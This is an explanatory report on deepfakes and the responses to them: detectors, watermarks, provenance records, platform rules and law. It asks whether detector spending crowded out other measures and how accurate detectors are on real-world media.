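# Deepfake detectors and institutional responses to synthetic media: do detectors displace other measures, and which measures reduced harm?

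## What are the possible responses to synthetic media, and how can their effect be judged?

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that someone has made or substantially altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. According to *Deepfake Defences* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, the word appeared in 2017 for videos that put the faces of female celebrities on the bodies of pornographic actors. It now also covers cloned voices, still images and live video calls. Many uses of the technology are harmless. Film studios use it in post-production, satirists use it for jokes, and people who have lost their speech to motor neurone disease use it to speak in something like their old voice. Governments and companies have tried to counter the harmful uses with detection software, hidden watermarks,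 signed records of a file's origin, platform rules, new offences, office procedures and lessons for viewers. Critics argue that detection software has taken money and attention that the other measures needed.

On January 22, 2026, US Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted on X a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney who had joined a protest inside a church in St Paul, Minnesota. Levy Armstrong's expression was neutral. Thirty-three minutes later, the White House posted the same photograph, altered to make her appear to be weeping, according to The Journal's *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney*, an Associated Press fact check. The White House post did not disclose the change. It had about 2.5 million views by that afternoon, according to the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested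 church protester in tears*, a reprinted Washington Post report.

Journalists and experts quickly and correctly identified the image as manipulated. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, laid one picture over the other and found manipulation. EFF, a digital rights group, reported that the New York Times ran both through Resemble.AI, a commercial detector, which rated Noem's version real and found signs of manipulation in the other. PetaPixel's *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested* (2026) reports that a Community Note on X (a correction that users write and rate) marked the post as digitally altered. A White House spokesman responded that "the memes will continue". It is unclear whether the editor used AI or ordinary photo software, although the Times got nearly identical pictures by asking two AI tools to alter Noem's photograph.

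The detector correctly identified the fake, but only after millions of people had seen it. Cases like this raise two questions. Have detectors taken money, attention and trust away from other responses? And which responses, including detectors, have reduced harm?

### From creation to harm

*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US standards agency NIST, divides the life of a synthetic file into creation, publication and consumption. For judging harm, it helps to split consumption into belief and action, because different measures stop people from believing a fake and from acting on it. The sequence is then creation, distribution, belief, action and harm.

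In a deepfake video-call fraud, a criminal copies an executive's face and voice from public footage, calls an employee and persuades them that the caller is genuine, and the employee sends the company's money. Ofcom cites a finance worker who transferred £20 million after such a call. Much can still be done to prevent the loss after the employee believes the caller but before they send the money. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a study of image generators, links the damage to the action requested, the authority of the supposed sender, the speed of spread and the checks made before anyone acts. In its example, a forged payment screenshot costs a firm money only if the accounts team accepts the image instead of checking the transaction records.

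Ofcom sorts harmful deepfakes into those that demean, defraud or disinform. It points out that a sexual deepfake can damage a woman's reputation, well-being and sexual autonomy even when every viewer knows it is fake. Proof that the video is synthetic may help a platform find it, but gives these viewers no new information. With political fakes, the harm lies mostly in what people come to believe, and any action, such as a vote, comes later and is hard to trace.

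Synthetic media can also do harm without any fake, because people can dismiss genuine evidence as AI-made. Researchers call this advantage for the guilty the "liar's dividend". In 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent the crowd at one of her rallies. Adam Rose, writing for the journalism institute Poynter (2026), describes how a video of Alex Pretti, whom federal agents killed in Minneapolis, drew many replies insisting that it was AI.

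The main responses act at different points on the path, and each depends on somebody doing something.

| Response | What it consists of | Where it acts | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on generators | Developers filter requests, clean training data and block outputs | Creation | The faker uses a generator that has such limits |
| Watermark | The generator hides a signal in its output | Enters at creation, helps at distribution and belief | The signal survives and someone looks for it |
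| Provenance record | A camera or program attaches a signed history to the file | Enters at creation, helps at belief | Platforms keep and display the record |
| Detector | Software estimates whether a file is synthetic | Distribution, belief or action | Someone runs it in time and heeds the result |
| Platform rules | A service labels, demotes or removes files and suspends accounts | Distribution | The service finds the file early |
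| Legal duties | Offences for makers and sharers, obligations for platforms | Creation and distribution, mostly by deterrence | Authorities enforce them |
| Organisational checks | Staff call back on a known number or seek a second approval | Action | Staff keep to the procedure under pressure |
| Media literacy | Viewers learn how to judge and check what they see | Belief | Viewers apply it without coming to doubt everything |

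These rows overlap more than the table shows. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023, for instance, requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that users meet illegal content, and Ofcom can fine those that fail. A platform can meet that duty with user reports, human moderators or a detector. If it uses a detector, the same money pays for both detection and compliance with a rule, so it is harder to test whether one has crowded out the other.

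Most surveys of the field recommend using several responses together. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) proposes a "stack" of them, on the grounds that detection fails when fakers adapt, watermarks cover only some generators and takedowns come after much of the damage is done. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) likewise recommends that risk management cover creation, publishing, detection and incident response. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't establish which of the responses reduce harm, and an organisation with a limited budget needs to know that.

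### Traces, watermarks and signed records

Press reports often use "AI detection" for three techniques that provide quite different evidence. The word "detector" properly applies to two of them, reading traces and reading watermarks.

Inference from traces needs only the file, so it does not depend on the faker's cooperation. Developers train a classifier on large collections of genuine and fake media to recognize patterns that generators tend to leave behind. *A Review of Tools and Technologies to Combat Deepfakes* (Erokhin and Komendantova, 2026) describes several: seams where a swapped face meets the head, unusual amounts of fine detail at certain frequencies, the absence of the flicker that blood flow causes in skin, and lip movements that do not match the speech. The classifier produces a score, and its operator chooses the threshold above which a file counts as synthetic. Lowering the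 threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files. Because the classifier learns patterns from the generators in its training data, its accuracy often drops on newer generators and on files that platforms have compressed.

A watermark requires the cooperation of the company that runs the generator. The generator either changes pixels or frequency components by amounts too small to see, or adds a pattern to the random noise from which many image models start. A matching detector then tests for the watermark, usually with a secret key. A positive result links the file to one company's tools, but a file that tests negative may have come from another company's generator, or someone may have removed the watermark. NIST notes that watermark detectors also produce false positives and false negatives.

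People who check a picture for Google's watermark, SynthID, can get contradictory answers. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes what happened when reporters uploaded the White House picture to Google's chatbot Gemini, as Google recommends, and asked for a SynthID check. The first result was that Google's AI had probably altered the picture. In the second, Gemini did not mention SynthID, called the picture an authentic photograph and described the weeping woman as stoic. The third was that Google's AI had not made the picture, though other tools might have. The Intercept had already published a story based on the first result and had to amend the text and headline. Outsiders could not tell whether the watermark reader or the chatbot had failed, because the public has no easy way to query SynthID except through Google's own tool. The problem persisted in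 July 2026, when Maarten Schenk's *Warning* (2026), a post for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, described Gemini contradicting its own earlier SynthID result on the same video file.

Yet a watermark can supply evidence that other methods don't. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that Snopes fact-checkers found a signal from SynthID, Google's watermark, in a picture of Senator Mitch McConnell covered in tubes in a hospital bed, which spread in 2026. The scene was invented, so there was no original photograph to compare it with.

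A signed record, by contrast, vouches for a file. Under the main open standard, Content Credentials (C2PA), a camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed statement of where the file came from and what has happened to it. Any later change to the file or the statement makes the signature invalid. The signature is either valid or invalid, so the check has no threshold to set. However, in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress that validated provenance does not prove that the content is true, and that trust in it depends on trust in the signer. Had the White House signed its altered photograph, the signature would have been valid, and a viewer would have learned of the edit only if the signing software had recorded it. A missing record proves nothing either, because most files have none.

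Platforms also use fingerprinting, or hash matching, which computes a short code from a file and compares it with codes from files already identified. This method only finds copies of known images, so it doesn't help judge new ones.

### Three questions for each incident

To credit a response with reducing harm, one has to know whether it took effect before the harm, whether the harm would probably have happened without it, and what other factors were at work at the same time.

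Timing is the first thing to consider because it settles many cases. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) argues that even a perfect classifier may not prevent a deception if no one can use it at the moment of contact, if the warning comes too late or if the recipient ignores it. A bank transfer has a sharp deadline, but removing an intimate image from a website can still help after a delay. Removing it after ten hours doesn't undo the exposure that has already happened, but it spares the victim further exposure on that site.

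It is harder to establish what would have happened without the response, because nobody observes it. For example, an alarm on a fake call does little good if the employee had already hung up. Randomised experiments can measure a response's effect on viewers' beliefs, and comparing similar incidents with and without the response can sometimes show its effect on fraud or abuse. For a single famous fake, researchers can usually only judge what was likely.

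Even when harm falls after a response, other possible causes make it hard to attribute the fall to that response. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares an index of deepfake risk, adjusted for media coverage, in the three months before and after each of 22 laws, platform policies and international agreements. Only a minority showed a statistically significant change after correction for the number of events tested. The index fell by 1.78 standard deviations after a TikTok policy of August 2020. It rose slightly after the EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but that rise could easily be chance. Both figures are weak evidence of the measures' effects, because the events were not randomly assigned and other things happened in the same months. One platform's rule is also a doubtful explanation for so large a fall in a general index, and the EU law's obligations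 did not yet apply when it entered into force.

The White House case does poorly on all three questions. The checks came after people had seen the image. They may have corrected some viewers and spared later ones a false belief, but they could not undo the humiliation or whatever effect the picture had on potential jurors. In The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026), one defence lawyer thought the post could conceivably prejudice the case, while another expected no meaningful sanction from a judge. There was also plenty of evidence besides the detector's result. Noem's original was already public, the officer's badge and the light through a curtain matched in both versions, Levy Armstrong's lawyer had been present and said she was calm, and the White House did not dispute the alteration. According to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, the change was apparent only beside the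 other photograph, so Noem's post accidentally did more to expose the fake than any software.

### What to count

Five quantities can serve as measures of harm, each with its own blind spot.

- Money lost is the clearest measure for fraud. Victims often stay silent, though, and attempts that failed leave little trace, so the savings from a good procedure are easy to miss.
- Hours online, from first posting to removal, suit platform rules and takedown laws. New uploads of the same file restart the clock.
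- People exposed usually means a view count, which includes repeat visits and people who came to see the debunking. Surveys are weaker still: in Ofcom's June 2024 poll 43% of respondents aged 16 and over believed they had met a deepfake in the past six months, a figure that leaves out every fake that fooled them.
- Beliefs changed require an experiment with a comparison group. Researchers must count errors in both directions, since a lesson that makes people reject everything lowers belief in fakes and in genuine footage alike.
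- Victims are the people whom a fake depicts, deceives or robs. Ofcom quotes a campaign group's estimate of more than 276,000 non-consensual sexual videos on the most popular deepfake sites, with over 4.2 billion views, but a count of videos does not give the number of women in them.

There is no way to convert these effects into a single score. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* does not compute one because public sources lack comparable outcome data and representative figures on exposure.

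Detector accuracy is missing from the list because it describes a tool's performance on a set of test files. Harm depends on whether anyone ran the tool on the file that mattered, when they did so, and what they did next. Accuracy figures can also mislead about the tool itself, because fakes are rare in most streams of real media. If p is the share of files that are fake, t the share of fakes that a detector catches, and f its false positive rate (the share of genuine files it wrongly flags), then the share of its alarms that are correct is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f). For example, suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine files. On 100,000 uploads of which 100 are fake, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. AUC, the usual laboratory score, does not reflect this because it measures how reliably a detector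 ranks a random fake above a random genuine file, regardless of how common fakes are.

Ho and colleagues would instead test whole scenarios, measuring how many attacks a system stops, how many legitimate calls and messages it lets through, how often its interventions are correct at a stated rate of fakes, and how early it intervenes. Letting legitimate traffic through matters because a response can also do harm, as when a bank refuses a customer's real voice or a newsroom rejects a witness's real video.

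## Has spending on detectors displaced other responses?

Even a detector that never made a mistake could do harm if buying it left an organisation with less money, time or will for something that would have worked better. Critics often say this happens, but the claim is harder to test than it looks. Testing it requires evidence that someone did less of something else because of the detectors, not just that a large sum was spent on them.

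Much of the evidence critics offer supports only the weaker claim that detectors are not enough by themselves. Hardly anyone, including the officials who pay for detectors, disputes that.

### Three ways it could happen

The most direct form of displacement is a budget swap, in which a funder with a fixed total spends more on detectors and therefore less on everything else. Confirming a swap would take a single funder's accounts over several years, with the total roughly steady, detector spending rising and other spending falling, and preferably a document naming the programme that gave up the money. Some budgets have a place to record such shifts. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, publishes yearly requests such as the *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), which covers its applied research on information technology. The summary of changes there has separate lines for reprogrammed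 money and for transfers that Congress directed, and both are zero for 2018 and 2019. A swap becomes implausible if the two responses draw on budgets that nobody can merge, or if other spending grows along with detector spending.

Detectors could displace other measures by taking up decision-makers' time, even where money is not short. A legislative committee holds a limited number of hearings, and a bank's head of security can complete only a few projects a year. If detectors take up that time, hearing agendas, bill counts and board minutes should show other measures being dropped after detectors were introduced. Evidence against displacement would be that governments that funded detectors created offences, platform duties and victim services about as quickly as governments that did not. A long list of detector initiatives is weak evidence either way, because the same lawmakers might otherwise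 have spent the time on something unrelated.

Institutions can also use a visible technical fix as an excuse for not taking other measures. For example, a bank might install software that detects cloned voices, announce it, and then put off a rule that staff must call customers back on a known number. The rule would have taken very little money or time, so neither explains the delay. The clearest evidence of this would be a decision-maker citing the detector when refusing or ending another measure. If banks with voice detectors adopted call-back rules as often as similar banks without them, the excuse would be a poor explanation. This problem is separate from misplaced trust in a detector's verdicts, because an institution can use the detector as an excuse without ever running it.

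### The critics' case

The most recent version of this argument is Gavin Wilde's *Pyrite or Panic?* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Wilde, who once directed Russia policy at the US National Security Council, accepts that machine learning has made fakes easier to produce and harder to tell from genuine recordings. He recommends better "institutional, rather than digital, backstops".

The philosopher Regina Rini argued in 2018 that recordings act as a backstop that keeps ordinary testimony honest, because people can check a witness's story against the video and anyone tempted to lie knows that a video may exist. Deepfakes weaken both effects. A digital backstop would restore them by testing the file, while an institutional one, on a natural reading, would rely on the organisations that collect recordings, check them and answer for their accuracy. The podcast *Rethinking Deepfake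 Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025) discussed how institutions, policy and law might take a "less technology-centric approach".

Wilde makes a claim about priorities and the value of digital tools. He could be right or wrong about either, whether or not any money or time has moved from one response to another.

The older criticism comes from *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, a 2019 report by Paris and Donovan for the research institute Data & Society. They point out that deceivers have never needed AI, because they can make "cheap fakes" by slowing a video down, hiring a lookalike or putting a false caption on footage of another event. A detector that looks for traces of a generator won't catch an unaltered clip with a false caption, so a policy built on such detectors would miss the easiest deceptions. Paris and Donovan also worry that if only a few experts decide what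 counts as evidence, people of colour, women and LGBTQA+ people are likely to remain exposed. They recommend against relying on technology alone.

Paris went further in an interview that Fox News quoted that September. "The panic around deepfakes justifies quick technical solutions that don't address structural inequality," she said. Her statement describes the excuse mechanism but is limited as evidence, since it includes no example of a measure that somebody refused or dropped because a technical solution was available.

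The fullest argument about attention is in the philosopher Habgood-Coote's *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023), which holds that people trust photographs largely because they trust the practices around them. Newsrooms have had editing software for decades, but readers kept believing news photographs because the profession treats manipulation as misconduct and punishes it. An American tabloid was already printing composite pictures in the 1920s and 1930s, while documentary photographers were building a professional identity in which "faker" was an insult. Habgood-Coote reasons that if norms secured trust then, asking how to detect a perfect fake is a poor place to begin now.

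He blames what he calls technochauvinism, the tendency to treat social problems as technical ones, overrate what machines can do and overlook the people who design and operate them. Public debate then focuses on uncanny videos more than on the distrust of media and politics that gives them their force. He concludes that governments and platforms could remove the financial incentives for deepfake pornography, ban its forums from mainstream sites and take down open-source deepfake tools, and that this "might be cheaper and more effective" than investing in detectors.

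Habgood-Coote gives no prices, so the comparison is a conjecture. Part of his reasoning is also out of date. He argued that a convincing deepfake took large image sets, computing power and considerable skill, and he cited the clumsy 2022 videos of Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin. Taking down tools and forums makes most sense while few people know how to make deepfakes. By January 2026 the New York Times could get a near copy of the White House's altered arrest photograph by asking two AI tools. Professional norms also have limits. They restrain people with a reputation to protect, and a fraudster on a video call has none. The White House does have one, but it responded to the exposure of its altered photograph by promising more memes.

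His case is strongest for sexual deepfakes, because they do harm even when viewers know they are fake. Measures against the people who make and host the videos address that harm directly.

The paper is weak as a measurement of attention, though, because Habgood-Coote quotes books and articles that call for technical solutions without counting how many do or comparing them with a wider sample. One of his main examples, a 2020 book by Nina Schick, proposes four responses, only one of them technical: public awareness, support for journalism and fact-checkers, tools for detection and authentication, and new institutions to counter political misinformation. He criticizes this list for propping up established media, not for neglecting social remedies.

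### The reply: detectors and institutions need each other

Some of the people who build detectors agree with much of this. GovernmentCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media* quotes Matt Turek, who managed DARPA's work in the area, comparing detectors to spam filters. He said they might help people recognise falsified media, but society would also need policy approaches and appropriate scepticism. His remarks suggest he did not want detectors to replace other measures, but officials can sincerely recommend several measures while their budgets fund only one.

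The better argument that detectors complement other responses is that they save staff time. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* notes that making a fake takes fewer resources than authenticating a file thoroughly. A newsroom or platform that checks everything by hand will therefore fall behind, while a rough automatic filter lets its staff concentrate on the doubtful files. Detectors also depend on people, because somebody has to decide what score justifies taking a video down or calling off an operation.

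Some detectors are designed to be used by a human analyst. Nextgov/FCW's *The imitation game*, an early 2024 survey of the US government's efforts, describes how researchers in DARPA's Semantic Forensics programme (SemaFor) can use the hours of footage available online to model how a particular public figure moves their face, tilts their head and speaks. The software then shows an analyst where a suspicious video departs from that person's habits, and the analyst judges whether the difference matters. The method is of little use to an office with no analysts, and of no use to a private person with hardly any footage online.

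John Wihbey, a media scholar at Northeastern University, is one of the critics but reaches a similar view. He argues in *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever* (2025) that technical proposals have drawn the most attention. He says they assume people will change their minds once a tool has verified a file, whereas many people distrust whoever vouches for it or no longer care. He wants platforms to subsidise journalism at arm's length, support local news and keep humans overseeing content. Yet he also calls technical tools "vital", and futile only if institutions do not recover. If he is right, it would be a mistake to cut spending on either detectors or institutions to pay for the other.

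How much detectors and other responses depend on each other varies with the task. *The Generative AI Paradox* observes that many institutional procedures treat certain proofs as informative because they used to be hard to fabricate. An institution can use a detector to try to make such a proof reliable again, or it can stop relying on the proof. A bank can stop relying on a caller's voice by adopting a call-back rule, so money spent on a voice detector might well have been better spent elsewhere. A human rights group with an anonymous video from a war zone may have little besides the file and whatever it can match to the file, so it needs both investigators and tools for them to use.

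So the critics and their opponents could both be right about different organisations. Financial accounts are the natural place to check whether detectors diverted resources from other responses on a large scale.

### Where the money went

US public spending is the best documented. DARPA's *Media Forensics (MediFor)* (2015), a call for proposals issued that September, opened the agency's first large programme. SemaFor followed in August 2019. Its notice, reproduced on the contracting website HigherGov as *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (2019), warned that purely statistical detection methods were "quickly becoming insufficient" and promised tools that would also attribute and characterise fakes.

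By early 2024 DARPA had spent more than $100 million on two projects against deepfakes, SemaFor and RED, according to Nextgov/FCW. RED was an effort to trace a deceptive file back to the model that made it. The figure does not include MediFor, so the agency's total since 2015 was probably higher. Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* reports the largest recorded cut, at the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research outside medicine.

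In the table, "no figure" means that the sources named in this section give none. It does not mean zero.

| Response | Programme or funder | Period | Sum | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors | DARPA, MediFor | From 2015 | No figure | Every year |
| Detectors | DARPA, SemaFor and RED | To early 2024 | More than $100 million | Yearly amounts, split between the projects |
| Detectors | NSF grants | To early 2024 | "Millions" | Exact and yearly amounts |
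| Detectors and authentication | US federal agencies together | Around 2023 | "Hundreds of millions" | Split between the two responses |
| Detectors | UK and EU programmes | All years | No figure | Everything |
| Detectors | Private investment in detection firms | All years | No figure | Everything |
| Provenance | C2PA and its member companies | All years | No figure | Everything |
| Media literacy | Public budgets | All years | No figure | Everything |
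| Platform rules | Fact-checkers and moderation staff | All years | No figure | Everything |
| Research on many subjects | NSF grants terminated | April 2025 | $328 million cut | Share for detection and disinformation |

The ratio of spending on detectors to spending on other responses can't be calculated from this table, because the table gives no separate total for any non-technical response. Its only precise sums are for detectors or for a mixture of responses.

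Better records, such as grant databases and investment announcements, would fill some of the gaps. DARPA's other budget books may also give yearly amounts for MediFor and SemaFor, which the 2019 book for information technology does not list. Other gaps would remain because some responses consist largely of staff time that is not budgeted separately. When a teacher spends an hour on fake videos, the cost is part of the school's salary bill. The standards group behind C2PA includes Adobe, Microsoft, Intel, Sony and the BBC, and much of what they spend on it is presumably their own engineers' time. A call-back rule takes a few minutes of an accountant's day. Detector projects have names, contracts and press releases, so their cost is easy to see. Comparisons of published budgets will therefore tend to show that most spending goes to detectors, whether or not it does.

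DARPA's spending of a little over $100 million on two deepfake projects across several years also looks in line with its other work. In 2019, it requested $442.6 million for information technology research in the 2020 fiscal year alone. A programme for interpreting conflicting and possibly deceptive sources received $16.9 million in 2018 and $17.8 million in 2019, and DARPA requested $25 million for it for 2020. Another programme, which builds bots to intercept impersonation attacks on computer users, cost between $10 million and $15.5 million a year.

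If DARPA had never funded a detector, the money would probably have gone to hunting botnets, restarting power grids after a cyberattack or some other defence technology. The agency funds research and development for national security, not school lessons, helplines for victims or moderators at social media companies. Spending on detectors could have displaced those measures only when Congress divided money between departments, and nothing in these records suggests that lawmakers were choosing between detectors and media literacy then.

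The NSF is a more promising place to look for displacement, because it funds both computer scientists who build detectors and social scientists who study why people believe false things. Money could in principle move between the two groups.

### The NSF terminations of April 2025

In April 2025 the NSF terminated about 430 research grants worth around $328 million. They included work on deepfake detection, as well as nearly two dozen projects on disinformation, election security, the protection of cyber-physical systems (machinery under computer control) and a cybersecurity scholarship scheme. Many of the other grants aimed to widen access to science education for minority and underserved students. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, reported 402 terminated grants and $233 million in savings.

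The $328 million is a poor measure of cuts to work on synthetic media. The average terminated grant was worth about $760,000. At that average, the two dozen projects would total about $18 million, under 6% of the $328 million, though their actual sizes may differ a good deal from the average. Several of them also had nothing to do with fakes.

In this case, spending on detection and on other responses fell together, whereas a simple budget swap would have moved them in opposite directions. DOGE presented the terminations as savings, so by its account the money did not move from one response to another either.

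People familiar with the agency told Nextgov/FCW that DOGE's arrival on April 14 drove the terminations. The grounds for termination depended on the research subject. The NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, had said that the agency would stop supporting research to combat misinformation where it could infringe on Americans' protected speech. That policy explains the termination of disinformation grants better than the termination of detection grants, since estimating whether a video is synthetic doesn't by itself restrict anyone's speech. Perhaps reviewers treated the two subjects as one. Staff complained that they did not know who was making the decisions, and the NSF declined to comment.

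Still, the terminations don't rule out that detectors displaced other measures. In the notation above, R = B − D, so a cut to the total budget B can reduce both D and R even if every dollar of D had previously come out of R. The terminations also don't show how the NSF divided its money in, say, 2019 to 2024. Finding that out would require data on applications as well as awards, in particular whether reviewers turned down good proposals on fact-checking or victim support in competitions that detection projects won.

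The shared funding cut is equally poor evidence that the responses support each other. Two research areas can lose funding together because the same officials dislike both, or because the same keyword search finds both. Whether each response works better when the other is present can't be tested with a list of cancelled grants. The terminations do establish that the largest documented loss had a political cause, and that detector research was among the areas cut.

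### Attention in Congress and on the platforms

Federal activity in early 2024 could suggest that detectors were drawing attention away from other measures. Nextgov/FCW found that federal agencies were funding detection and authentication while Congress had not agreed on any significant legislation. A White House order had told the Commerce Department to report on watermarks and tools for identifying synthetic media. The Federal Trade Commission was running a public contest for technical solutions to voice cloning.

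But lawmakers had other reasons for not legislating. Some believed that the First Amendment limited what federal agencies could do. Representative Ted Lieu doubted that Congress could pass a law against someone making deepfakes in a basement. Senator Todd Young worried about how AI rules would affect American business, though he thought most members saw a role for government. These obstacles would have existed even if DARPA had never funded a detector. Lieu also looked beyond detectors. The best weapons he could name were stricter moderation by social media companies, limits on deepfakes by political actors and a more sceptical public.

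Later events also count against the idea that detectors had used up lawmakers' attention. Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023, and Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate deepfakes, in 2025. The incident-monitoring study described earlier examined 22 laws, platform policies and international agreements. Some laws require companies to offer detection tools or mark AI output, so a single vote can advance both legislation and detection. These measures might still have come sooner without detectors, but nobody has compared legislatures in a way that would show it.

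If companies use detectors as an excuse to cut other measures, this should be easiest to see at platforms, which cut staff and announce tools in public. Wihbey accuses social media companies of dismantling trust and safety teams and defunding civic integrity work while embracing generative AI without proportional safeguards, but he gives no figures. His description suggests that companies reduced safety work in general more than that they replaced staff with detectors, since safeguards were lacking too.

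Meta cut back its fact-checking without replacing it with a detector. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on Community Notes, as X already did. Mark Zuckerberg's stated reasons were political bias among fact-checkers and excessive censorship, and he did not argue that software had made them unnecessary. In the same announcement, Meta limited its automated scanning to illegal and high-severity violations and left lesser ones to user reports. Its labels for AI-made content did not replace the fact-checkers either, since Meta had introduced them the year before, while the fact-checking programme was still running.

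A more troubling example is TikTok, which in August 2025 put several hundred British trust and safety jobs at risk, saying that it would move work to other offices and make more use of automated moderation. This is close to what the excuse mechanism predicts, since management cited a technical system while planning to cut staff. But that system looks for every kind of rule-breaking, from violence to spam, and identifying synthetic media is a small part of its work. Relocating jobs also saves money however well the software works. Blaming deepfake detectors in particular would require evidence that TikTok relied on them when deciding which moderators to cut.

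## How accurate are detectors on the media people actually meet?

Several companies that sell detectors advertise accuracy above 98%. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran nine commercial image tools on political pictures from social media, and four scored below 65%. The advertised figures may well be correct for the files the companies tested, but the files people meet online tend to be newer, smaller and more heavily processed.

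### From pixels to a verdict

To score a picture, a trained detector first shrinks it to a fixed size, commonly between 224 and 384 pixels a side. Many deepfake detectors also find a face and crop away everything else, so a forged picture of a stolen ballot box gives them nothing to work on. A neural network then converts the pixels into a long list of measurements of texture, edges, noise and shape. Its last layer combines them into two scores, r for real and s for synthetic, which the software turns into a probability:

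P(fake) = e^s / (e^s + e^r)

Equal scores give 0.5, and most tools call a file fake above that point.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until s tends to exceed r on the fakes. Nobody specifies which patterns the network should use, so it may depend on a flaw in one generator, or on a compression setting that happened to differ between the genuine and fake examples.

A video detector usually scores a sample of frames and combines the results. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) write that the detector their company, BitMind, runs on videos of people samples about 16 frames by default, so a brief forgery in a long clip can fall between the sampled frames.

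Small edits cause a related problem in still pictures. BitMind's image detector almost always scored pictures with one AI-filled region higher than genuine ones, with AUCs of 0.98 or more for four such editing tools. But at the 0.5 threshold it caught only 41% to 53% of the edited pictures, probably because the genuine pixels around the edit lowered the score. One remedy is to cut the picture into patches and base the score on the most suspicious tenth. Part of LOGER, a detector built for degraded images, does this (Wu, Lu and colleagues, *LOGER*, 2026).

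### Why the traces fade

A detector can do badly on a generator that makes pictures in an unfamiliar way. Miyachi and Uys tested their detector on 21 generators, and it distinguished pictures from 18 of them from genuine photographs almost without error. It did worst on Hourglass (AUC 0.856), which produces pixels directly. Most current image generators work on a compressed version of the picture and then expand it with a decoder. The researchers suspect that their detector relies partly on the pattern this expansion leaves. It must also use something else, because it did well on two generators of an older type that have no such decoder.

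Detectors therefore lose accuracy over time, though not always quickly. On a fixed set of pictures from recent generators, the November 2025 version of BitMind's detector had an AUC of 0.842. The April 2026 version, whose training included output from the same generators, had 0.902. On video, the figures were 0.864 and 0.936. The April version also flagged 92% of the fake pictures and 80% of the fake videos that participants in BitMind's own competition made more than two months later.

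JPEG compression discards fine detail that people barely notice but that contains much of the evidence detectors use. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels and further distorts the texture. Platforms both compress and resize images, and about 87% of the political pictures that Lin and colleagues collected had a resolution of 720p or 480p. Degradation can produce false alarms as well as misses. Wu and colleagues show genuine photographs that LOGER classified as fake because lens flare, colour noise or heavy compression resembled flaws in generated images.

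Captions and filters hide parts of the face and add new edges to the image. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* using DeepFake-MIX, a collection of more than 50,000 clips. It combines fakes from 26 generation methods, older research videos, and clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms. They overlaid some of the research videos with translucent logos, subtitles, scrolling viewer comments, and stickers or emojis. The table gives the percentage accuracy of one standard network, ResNet50, after training on each of three older collections of face forgeries.

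| Training collection | Original clips | Logos | Subtitles | Scrolling comments | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 75.7 | 61.1 | 65.9 | 52.7 | 61.1 |
| Celeb-DF | 89.2 | 60.4 | 49.5 | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| DeeperForensics | 99.8 | 65.8 | 72.6 | 82.0 | 67.3 |

The version that was nearly perfect on the original clips lost about a third of its accuracy when the clips had a translucent logo. Scrolling comments reduced the other two versions to close to the accuracy of random guessing on an evenly split test.

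Beauty filters caused errors in both directions. Before any retouching, ResNet50 already wrongly flagged 27.1% of genuine faces, and heavy skin smoothing raised that to 39.3%. Heavy brightening raised the share of fakes it missed from 21.7% to 35.0%. (Yang and colleagues count genuine media as the positive class, so a "false negative" in their tables is a genuine face that the detector flagged.)

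Detection rates also varied by forgery method. They were 81.8% and 79.3% for two face-swapping tools that regenerate the face and background together, and 93.7% for DeepFaceLab, which generates only the face. These figures appear to come from tests on fakes alone, so they do not measure false alarms.

The detectors in these tests were research models, and software added the decorations. Including decorated clips in the training data recovered about five points of accuracy on real social media clips. The paper's summary figures for performance outside the laboratory (68.2%, 69% and 80%) disagree, so its tables are a better source.

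### Tests on fakes that circulated

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on files collected in 2024 from social media and from users of a deepfake detection platform. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Open-source detectors had AUCs 50% lower on its video, 48% lower on its audio and 45% lower on its images than on earlier benchmarks. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a detector that loses half of a near-perfect AUC does little better than guessing.

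Miyachi and Uys report that the best open detectors on the benchmark had AUCs of 0.63 on video and 0.56 on images, while the best commercial detectors had 0.79 on video and 0.90 on images. Commercial detectors still did worse than human forensic analysts.

Those results are for the detectors available at the time. BitMind's April 2026 version reaches an AUC of 0.822 on the same videos and 0.915 on the same images, roughly level with the best earlier commercial result on images and slightly above it on video. A detector with a respectable AUC can still miss many fakes when it is set to flag very few genuine files. When Miyachi and Uys set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine files, it caught 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos.

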